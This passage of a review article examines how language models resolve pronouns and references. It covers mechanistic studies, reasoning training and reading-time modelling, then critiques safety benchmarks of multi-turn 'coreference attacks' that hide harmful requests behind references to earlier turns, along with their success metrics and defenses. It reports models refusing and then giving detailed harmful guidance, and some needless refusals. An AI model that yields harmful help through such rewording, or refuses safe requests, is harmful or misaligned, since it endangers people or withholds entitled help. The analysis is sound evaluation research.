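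When that first sentence was absent, the choices of four of the five models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is, but most of these correlations disappeared when it was added. The customer's pronoun then predicted the model's choice better than the stereotype did in all five models. The effect was especially strong in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025 that had shown very little bias in either direction without the added sentence.

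An unrelated first sentence with no pronoun changed the answers less in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, so extra text alone doesn't account for most of the effect. Kumar and colleagues also found that in 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, the answers depended on context in a way that a uniform tendency to repeat the last pronoun could not produce. The study has no human baseline, and people might be swayed too.

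### Three possible mechanisms

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the causes inside the models. Their main example introduces a technician with "they", then mentions a customer with "she", and then leaves a blank that refers to the technician. Each of the three mechanisms they consider gives a different answer:

| Mechanism | Source of the pronoun | Answer |
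|---|---|---|
| Group binding | The pronoun that the text gave the technician | They |
| Recency | The last pronoun in the text | She |
| Stereotype | The pronoun the model prefers for a technician without context | He |

The answer alone shows which cue won, but the model may have represented the others too. To find out, Trinley and colleagues changed the model's internal state while it was running. Vashistha and colleagues had switched off whole layers of a model, whereas this method changes selected directions within one layer:

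1. Run the model on a base text, such as the one above, and on a source text in which the pronouns differ.
2. At one layer, record the internal state for each text. The state is a long vector, written h.
3. Rotate both vectors with a learned matrix R, and replace some of the base text's coordinates with those from the source text.
4. Rotate the result back, let the model finish, and check whether it gives the answer that the mechanism predicts.

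With m as a list of ones and zeros that marks the coordinates to replace, and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the new state is

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ⊙ R·h_base + m ⊙ R·h_source].

Training adjusts R and m so that the swap produces the predicted answer as often as possible. The score is the share of swaps on held-out examples that produce the predicted answer.

Different mechanisms often predict the same answer, so Trinley and colleagues built three sets of text pairs to separate them. In one set, the source text introduces the technician with "she" and never mentions a customer. Binding and recency both predict "she", while the stereotype predicts "he". If a swap makes the model answer "he", neither binding nor recency can have caused that answer.

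A search of six models from 2024 and 2025 found coordinates for all three mechanisms in each model, with best scores between 0.60 and 1.00. Because training selects coordinates that produce the predicted answer, a high score shows only that changing them can steer the model, not that the model normally uses them in this way.

A further test applied the coordinates learned for one mechanism to the text pairs designed for the others. Recency was distinct from the other two mechanisms. In Gemma 2 9B, its coordinates scored 0.99 on the recency pairs, and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two sets. The coordinates for binding and stereotype tended to succeed and fail together, and Trinley and colleagues describe them as one overlapping subspace, although their conclusion refers to three separable subspaces. The evidence is stronger for two mechanisms, one tied to the person's occupation and one to the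 position of the last pronoun, than for three.

"Stereotype" is also a loose label for these results, because each model had a general preference for one pronoun that depended little on the occupation. Without context, OLMo 2 1B preferred "he" for every occupation, including nurses and receptionists. OLMo 2 7B preferred "she" for nearly all of them, including engineers and surgeons.

### How well a mixture fits

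None of the mechanisms explained the models' behavior on its own, so Trinley and colleagues combined them. They followed the approach of *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which found that models look up linked items in several ways at once. Given the text "Ann likes tea and Bob likes coffee", a model could find Bob's drink by its place in the list, by the word "Bob", or by a pointer to "coffee" itself.

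In the pronoun version, g, r and s are the pronouns favored by binding, recency and stereotype. Each candidate pronoun a receives the score

score(a) = w_G·[a = g] + w_R(r)·[a = r] + w_S(s)·[a = s],

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights for recency and stereotype can differ from one pronoun to another. A standard formula (softmax) then turns the scores into probabilities.

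According to the paper's abstract, the mixture accounts for 91% to 99.5% of model behavior. This range comes from Jensen-Shannon similarity, which compares two sets of probabilities and equals 1 when they are identical. It is not the percentage of answers predicted correctly. If the mixture gives "he" a 60% probability and "she" 40%, while the model's probabilities are the reverse, the similarity is still about 0.97, even though the mixture favors the wrong pronoun.

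Even a single mechanism can score highly on this measure:

| Model | All three | Binding only | Recency only | Stereotype only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.995 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.970 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.958 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.946 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.856 | 0.870 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.964 | 0.864 | 0.935 | 0.947 |

OLMo 2 1B has the best fit of all ten models, but if its stereotype is "he" for every occupation, a constant preference for "he" already reaches 0.991.

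Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency and stereotype explain most of the models' pronoun choices and that binding adds little. This is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy. In the test with one extra sentence, choosing the last pronoun is always wrong, and choosing a fixed pronoun for each occupation would be right about a third of the time. Yet Gemma 2 9B got 80.4% right and Qwen2.5 72B got 82.0%, so both must have made considerable use of the pronoun that the text gave the first person mentioned. The mixture may not reflect this because Trinley and colleagues fitted it to answers that the models gave after an internal swap, not to their ordinary answers.

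The same test partly updates the 34-point drop. One extra sentence lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average across the ten models, though they chose from three pronouns instead of four. The losses ranged from 8 to 42 points, and larger models were not always more robust. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 90.4% to 48.8%, slightly below the 8B version's 51.2%.

### Two copying routes

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Trinley and colleagues looked for heads that retrieve the occupation together with its pronoun, and for heads that repeat the last pronoun. They identified both kinds by moving one head's output at a time between two versions of a text with the same sentences in a different order. Then they switched off the heads with the largest effect and tested the model on 50 new examples.

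In some models, the first route depends on a small number of attention heads. Switching off 11 selected heads reduced OLMo 2 1B's accuracy from 94% to 16%, and switching off 29 reduced Qwen2.5 7B's from 88% to 30%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered each model's accuracy by only 7 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the selected heads had no more effect than switching off random ones.

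The mechanism that repeats the last pronoun seems to be spread over many attention heads. Trinley and colleagues had to switch off 72 heads in OLMo 2 1B before its accuracy fell from 80% to 44%. Accuracy rose in two other models, from 46% to 90% in Qwen2.5 7B when they switched off one head, and from 48% to 76% in Llama 3.1 8B when they switched off 21.

They interpret these gains as a sign that the routes compete and that the right answer emerges once the copying stops. That would be striking, because it would mean the model had the right pronoun available and copied a more recent one instead. But in the example they print for this test, the last pronoun before the blank is also the right one, so it's unclear why copying it would have hurt. The gains need a closer look before they can count as evidence of competition.

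*When Context Changes*, the study of outdated values, provides better evidence that a model can have the right information and not use it. When Qwen2.5 7B answered with a user's old preference, a simple classifier that received only the model's internal state still gave the current preference an average probability of 85%. With the labels shuffled, the figure was at most about 6%.

### Reasoning training

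More deliberate reasoning might help a model select the right information when it is available. In an early attempt, Gautam and colleagues asked Flan-T5-XXL, a model from 2022, to think step by step, and its accuracy on RUFF fell.

Models trained in reasoning do better on pronoun tasks. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, compared six models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. About three quarters of that training data was math, code and logic problems. In three of the six test datasets, the model has to identify who a pronoun refers to, and in the other three, including RUFF with and without an extra sentence, it has to fill in a missing pronoun.

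In Gautam's pooled results for the models, accuracy rose on all six datasets, by an average of 31% in relative terms (equivalent to an increase from 40% to about 52%). But most of the models were only just above chance on the datasets where chance performance is known. One extra sentence in RUFF still lowered accuracy after the reasoning training.

Some of the gain came from learning to follow instructions. Five of the six original models had not been trained to do this, and their answers were often incomplete or named more than one pronoun. Such answers almost disappeared in the reasoning versions. Llama 3.3 70B, the only original model with this training, gained less and got worse on two of the three tests that involve filling in a missing pronoun.

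Gautam also compared the Qwen reasoning models with versions that had ordinary instruction training. The reasoning versions did better on questions about who a pronoun refers to, but ordinary instruction training helped more with filling in a missing pronoun. Reasoning training therefore seems to help models identify a referent, but there is less evidence that it helps them keep using the right pronoun for that person.

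Two people checked 720 of the answers by hand. The errors that remained after reasoning training included choosing the wrong person, choosing the wrong pronoun, and using the right pronoun in the wrong form, as in "hers grading policy". Of the 116 answers that changed from wrong to right, 78% came with plausible reasoning about who was who. The written reasoning often appealed to sentence structure, to which person was closest to the pronoun, and to gender stereotypes about names and jobs. These shortcuts can give the right answer on natural texts but the wrong one on texts designed to defeat them. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily show how a model reached its answer.

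### Breaking the chains in longer texts

RUFF's texts are only a few sentences long. In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026) studied whole stories and articles, and compared the models' predictions with people's reading times. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is unexpected. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to a language model. It is defined as −log₂ P(word | earlier text), so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

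Kajikawa and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 family of models that predicts English reading times better than many larger models do. They first measured how much surprisal improved a statistical prediction of reading times that already used each word's length, frequency and position. Beyond about 20 tokens of earlier text, adding more made surprisal more useful, up to 500 to 1,000 tokens.

To test whether coreference chains caused this benefit, they altered the earlier text and measured the surprisal of the original words:

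- In the coreference condition, they replaced people and things that the text mentions more than once with pronouns. In a saloon scene, "the tall buffalo hunter" and "Blue Throat" both become "he", and the passage ends with "He leered at him."
- In the control condition, they replaced people and things that the text mentions only once. "Customers hastily vacated their tables" becomes "They hastily vacated them", but the hunter and Blue Throat keep their names.

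The two conditions changed similar numbers of tokens, 22,695 and 21,640. Breaking the chains removed 16.5% to 42.4% of the predictive power of surprisal for the smallest GPT-2 model, depending on the texts and the reading-time measure. The control condition usually removed less. The conditions did not differ for Provo, a collection of texts that average only 60 tokens, or when the model had fewer than about ten tokens of context.

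This control is much better than the one in the coreference attack on visual dialogue, but it doesn't rule out one alternative explanation. Replacing "Blue Throat" with "he" removes both the link to later mentions and an earlier instance of a name that recurs. A model that relies only on word repetition would therefore be worse at predicting the name's next appearance. The control can't have this effect because its words never recur. The loss could come partly from missing repetition, much as a high score on RUFF's simplest items can come from copying.

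Kajikawa and colleagues also ran a small check on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from 2026. It answered 60 two-choice questions about ten of the texts, getting all of them right with the originals, 55 with the chains broken and 54 in the control condition. Replacing the main characters with pronouns throughout a text lowered this recent model's accuracy only slightly. However, the questions still used the characters' names, and some of the texts are well-known stories.

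*Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on texts in which a phrase such as "the metal furniture" refers back to a metal chair. For four of the models, the phrase was least surprising when its antecedent was recent and featured in the text's title, and most surprising when neither was true. A similar, competing object elsewhere in the text, such as a wooden desk, slows people down, but it did not have the expected effect on any of the models. With 16 to 19 texts per experiment, a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

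### Which edits should work

The mixture formula gives a rough ranking of edits. Assume that all the weights are positive and that they don't depend on the pronoun. The right pronoun's lead over the second person's pronoun is then

- w_G + w_S − w_R if the stereotype matches the right pronoun
- w_G − w_R if it matches neither
- w_G − w_R − w_S if it matches the second person's pronoun.

Models should make the most errors in the last case, where recency and stereotype both favor the wrong pronoun. For example, in a chat about a mechanic who uses "she", an attacker could add a late remark about a man, so that both favor "he". Gautam and colleagues left such cases out of their error analysis because the two causes can't be told apart. The ranking is untested in dialogue, as are most of the expectations below.

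| Edit to the history | Expected result | Status in dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Add a late remark about someone with a different pronoun | The model uses that pronoun for the first person | Prediction from short texts |
| Choose a second person whose pronoun also fits the stereotype | More errors of the same kind | Prediction |
| Repeat the first person's name and pronoun just before the question | Fewer errors | Prediction |
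| Move an outdated value closer to the question | The model returns the outdated value | Tested with user preferences |
| Replace a distant noun with a synonym | Little effect through recency, possibly some through binding | Prediction |

The first two edits apply when the model has to produce a pronoun. If the user asks, "What did she say about the brakes?", a late remark about a man should do little harm, because "she" doesn't fit him. A second woman mentioned late would be a competing referent, but she could also make the question ambiguous for people. A fair test needs a second woman whom the rest of the conversation clearly rules out, for example because she has never seen the car.

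Testing the prediction about synonyms would help to separate binding from recency. RUFF repeats "the accountant" word for word, so a model may find the right pronoun by looking for the same noun. Changing the first mention to "the bookkeeper" would not move the last pronoun, so a drop in accuracy would probably mean that the model relied on the matching noun to connect the two mentions. The stereotype mechanism has no obvious role when the pronoun is "it", so recency is the main worry for questions like "What color is it?"

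*When Context Changes* is again the closest test in dialogue format. Its conversations include a remark that an old preference is no longer current. Moving this remark closer to the question, with the wording unchanged, made Qwen2.5 7B return the old preference 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never returned the old preference in either case.

The kind of preference mattered as well as recency. When an old value of the preference in question came up again near the end, Qwen usually answered with it, even if a different kind of preference had changed more recently. By analogy, a late remark about the cat's color should interfere more with a question about the dog's color than a late remark about the weather would.

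Newer models made similar errors when given much longer histories. Given warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although nine of Opus's 22 failures came from answers that hit the length limit. Both models were right in all 40 cases when they received only the final state. One misleading sentence is therefore unlikely to be a good test of such models, and a long history with many competing mentions of the same kind would be a better one.

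## Safety tests that refer back to earlier turns

The same words can be a harmless request in one conversation and a harmful one in another, depending on what "it" or "that" refers to. A safety test can check whether a model's response depends on what the request refers to or only on the words in the last turn. A model that relied on those words alone would sometimes help with a harmful request in neutral wording and sometimes refuse a harmless request that sounds alarming. The main tests of this kind contain only harmful requests, so they can't detect needless refusals.

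### Harmful answers with and without a dialogue

*CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) started with 100 harmful requests in each of 14 categories, such as privacy violation and financial crime. GPT-4 expanded each request into a three-turn dialogue in which the last turn refers back to the earlier ones. Yu and colleagues gave both the original requests and the 1,400 dialogues to five small open models from 2023 and 2024. A classifier labelled each answer harmful or harmless, and GPT-4 scored how harmless it was from 0 to 10.

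| Model | Harmful answers: single request | Harmful answers: dialogue | Mean harmlessness: single request | Mean harmlessness: dialogue | "Attack success rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 34.7% | 53.5% | 4.37 | 5.23 | 31.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 14.5% | 39.4% | 8.54 | 4.64 | 56.0% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 34.9% | 11.0% | 6.84 | 7.36 | 30.5% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 7.4% | 13.5% | 9.17 | 9.16 | 15.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 15.3% | 8.85 | 9.13 | 13.9% |

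According to the classifier, harmful answers became more common for three models and less common for two, although Mistral's 1.3-point change could easily be chance. GPT-4's scores show a clear decline only for LLaMA2. For Alpaca, the classifier found many more harmful answers in the dialogues, but GPT-4 rated the answers as less harmful on average.

The classifier was built to judge a single question and answer, so a vague last question may have affected some of its labels. It agreed with human raters more than 85% of the time in samples of 100 answers per model. That agreement is high enough to support LLaMA2's 25-point rise, but ChatGLM3's six-point rise is less certain.

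### A success rate that ignores improvements

The "attack success rate" in the last column is not the share of harmful answers. Let sᵢ be the harmlessness score of a model's answer to single request i, and dᵢ the score of its answer to the matching dialogue. The rate is then the share of the N items whose score fell:

ASR = (1/N) × (number of items with dᵢ < sᵢ).

A drop from 10 to 9 counts as a successful attack, though both answers are safe. A rise from 0 to 10 cancels nothing.

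This is how LLaMA3 can have a success rate of 30.5% while its harmful answers fall by two thirds. About 427 of its 1,400 answers scored lower in the dialogue, but the number the classifier labelled harmful fell from about 490 to 154. The average harmlessness score rose by 0.52, so the improvements must have outweighed the losses.

The success rate would be well above zero even if the dialogues had no effect. If scores varied only by chance, rises and falls would be equally common, and the rate would be (1 − t)/2, where t is the share of items whose score stayed the same. If 40% stayed the same, the rate would be 30%. GPT-4 also scored the five models' answers side by side, so one model's score could change because another model's answer did.

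Later work repeats these figures without the definition. *Defensive M2S* (2026), for example, cites attack success rates of 14% to 56% for coreference attacks. Many readers will take 56% as the share of harmful answers, but that share was 39.4% for the same model.

The problem extends beyond coreference. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Sixty-six measured attack success, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Wan and colleagues then applied eight evaluators from these papers to the same 1,040 answers, which Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave under a single-turn attack.

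The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. One human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable than Llama 3 under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%) but less vulnerable under OpenAI's moderation tool (3.5% against 7.7%).

The evaluators disagree partly because they define success differently. One counts every answer that doesn't refuse, while others require something closer to real harm. Other disagreements come from errors. The moderation tool flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers that the annotator did not count, and 32 of them appear to have been refusals that mentioned a dangerous subject. The cut-off also changes the success rate. With the same scores from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% with a cut-off of 3 and 1.3% when only the top score counted.

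Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion for harm, check the evaluator against a small labelled sample, and report its prompt, version and cut-off. For a paired test like CoSafe, it would also help to report how many answers changed from harmless to harmful and how many changed the other way.

### Is the reference the cause?

Besides changing the referring expression in the single requests, CoSafe's dialogues add earlier turns and more information about the subject. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra information helped some models avoid harmful answers. In a failed attack that they print, the earlier turns describe the danger explicitly, and Mistral answers more carefully than it does to the single request.

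GPT-4 wrote the assistant's earlier replies, so the tested models were continuing from replies that were not their own. Some of those replies contain warnings or refusals, which could make the next answer more cautious. In one printed example, the last turn still contains the key words of the original request but places them in a fictional setting, so a harmful answer to that dialogue is weak evidence about the effect of coreference.

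LLaMA2 had the largest rise in harmful answers, but its helpfulness score also fell, from 7.76 to 3.64 out of 10. The dialogues may therefore have made its answers worse in general.

The rewording sometimes changed the request as well. Yu and colleagues checked 50 dialogues by hand and found that in three of them (6%) the meaning had drifted or the request had become milder. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Milder requests should lead to fewer harmful answers, so they can't explain LLaMA2's rise, but they could explain a small part of LLaMA3's fall.

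A matched control would need four versions of each item:

| Version | History | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Names the subject |
| B | Original history | Names the subject |
| C | Original history | Refers back to the subject |
| D | History about a harmless subject | Same words as C |

With h for the share of harmful answers, CoSafe measures h(C) − h(A), which combines two effects:

- effect of the reference: h(C) − h(B)
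- effect of the history: h(B) − h(A)

LLaMA2's 24.9-point rise could come from either one alone or from any mix of the two. People would have to confirm that versions B and C are requests for the same thing. Version D identifies a model that refuses anything vague, because such a model would do well on C without working out what the last turn refers to.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) shows why a random comparison is useful too. The experiment deleted up to 15% of the user's words, chosen as the likely cause of an unsafe reply, and replayed the conversation. This made 55.8% of the unsafe conversations safe according to one judge and 70.4% according to another. Matched random deletions made 27.4% and 27.6% safe. A researcher who deleted only the antecedent could therefore attribute to the coreference link an effect that many other deletions would have had.

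### Newer models and the same last turn

In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) came close to comparing versions C and D. They tested models from 2026 on everyday hazards in conversations with images, where the user means no harm. In each of 60 conversations, they edited one earlier user message so that the hazard either remained or disappeared. They kept the last request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies the same. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 meters and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 meters tall.

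Each model answered each version three times. The table shows how often it supported the user's plan.

| Model | Hazard present | Hazard removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

A model that considered only the last turn would have the same rate in both columns. The gaps are 64 to 72 points, so these models used the earlier message. They were also somewhat too cautious, since they failed to support the plan in 15% to 29% of the trials without the hazard. Claude Opus 5.5 classified all the answers, including its own. The edit changed a fact in the history and not the referring expression, so this test doesn't measure the effect of replacing a name with "it".

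The full DailySafe test has 195 conversations and shows much larger differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 handled the hazard safely in 92.7% of them, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, did so in 2.9%. Deng and colleagues also put all the user's messages into a single turn. Across 16 models, the average fell only from 57.4% to 56.2%; seven models improved and nine got worse. Spreading the same information over several turns therefore did not consistently cause failures.

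*TAF-MED* (2026) tested new follow-up questions in medical conversations where the user says they intend to treat themselves. Unsafe answers rose from 26.4% in the first turn to 63.0% in the second. A rise like this could appear in a coreference test even if the models resolved every reference correctly.

In some failures, the model seems to judge only the last turn. In case studies from *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), several models refused an unsafe request and then gave detailed guidance when the user asked questions that seemed legitimate on their own. The case studies illustrate the failure but don't measure how common it is.

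### Two defenses and their cost

Yu and colleagues tried two defenses on ChatGLM3 and Mistral. One was a general instruction to keep answers safe when a request is unsafe. The other had the model identify the references in the last turn, rewrite the question without them and then answer. Engineers use similar rewriting as a fix in question answering.

| Model | Defense | Harmful answers | Helpfulness (1 to 10) |
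|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | None | 13.5% | 7.99 |
| ChatGLM3 | Safety instruction | 9.1% | 7.53 |
| ChatGLM3 | Resolve references first | 9.7% | 7.32 |
| Mistral | None | 15.3% | 8.41 |
| Mistral | Safety instruction | 10.4% | 7.69 |
| Mistral | Resolve references first | 12.9% | 7.55 |

The safety instruction reduced harmful answers by about a third for both models. Resolving the references reduced them less and lowered helpfulness more. If unresolved references were the main problem, resolving them should have helped more than the safety instruction, but small models may resolve references badly even when told to do so. The prompt for resolving references also included a worked example that ended in a refusal, so some of the benefit may come from that example. The experiment did not include LLaMA2 or Alpaca, whose harmful answers had increased most.

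Yu and colleagues interpret the lower helpfulness as a sign that the models refused more often. But every request in CoSafe is meant to be harmful, so a defense should increase refusals. The drawback that matters to users is how many ordinary requests a model refuses after the change, and measuring that would require harmless dialogues like those in version D.

### Reference compared with other strategies

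*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at ICLR 2026, compared reference attacks with six other strategies. People wrote the user's side of 4,053 dialogues in Chinese and English, and one of three language models supplied the assistant's replies. The tested models then answered with these dialogue histories as context. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10, and an attack counted as successful if the lowest score in the dialogue was below 7.

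| Strategy | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 29% | 22% | 46% | 35% |
| Invented scene | 27% | 25% | 46% | 51% |
| Probing questions | 38% | 30% | 44% | 35% |
| Role play | 40% | 40% | 46% | 51% |
| False argument | 54% | 39% | 57% | 41% |
| Change of topic | 46% | 46% | 48% | 64% |
| Reversal of purpose | 78% | 72% | 69% | 81% |

The reference strategy had the lowest average success rate, 33%, compared with 75% for reversal of purpose. Cao and colleagues suggest that recent safety improvements have partly dealt with coreference attacks. Their comparison of strategies on the same models can't confirm this, because it doesn't measure change over time. The reference strategy also combines pronouns with neutral descriptions, so its success rate doesn't show the effect of pronouns alone.

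The scoring rule affects these rates. In the main results, the models' average scores for each type of harm lie between about 6.6 and 8.3, so with a cut-off of 7, small differences in score can decide whether an attack counts as successful. Counting only the lowest score in each dialogue can also make strategies that need more turns look stronger. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of scoring below 7, the attack would succeed in 27% of three-turn dialogues and 65% of ten-turn ones. Change of topic has the second-highest success rate here, but Cao and colleagues describe it as one of the weakest strategies in their main analysis, which uses average scores and a partly different set of models.

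Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, found almost the reverse ranking. They tested 13 open models on ten ways in which earlier turns can make a request risky, with ten dialogues for each. When a later pronoun or omission referred back to risky content, 61.5% of the conversations got a negative score, meaning the model's answers made the risk worse to some degree. Only pressure from a relationship built up over the conversation had a higher rate, 70.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reversal of purpose had the lowest rate, 32.3%.

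The rates are probably somewhat high, because the automatic judge gave the lower score in 38 of its 40 disagreements with a human annotator. With only ten dialogues per mechanism, a few difficult topics could also move reference up or down the ranking. Neither benchmark includes a version of each dialogue that names the referent in the last turn, so the opposite rankings could come from the topics, the models or the judges rather than from how well models resolve references.
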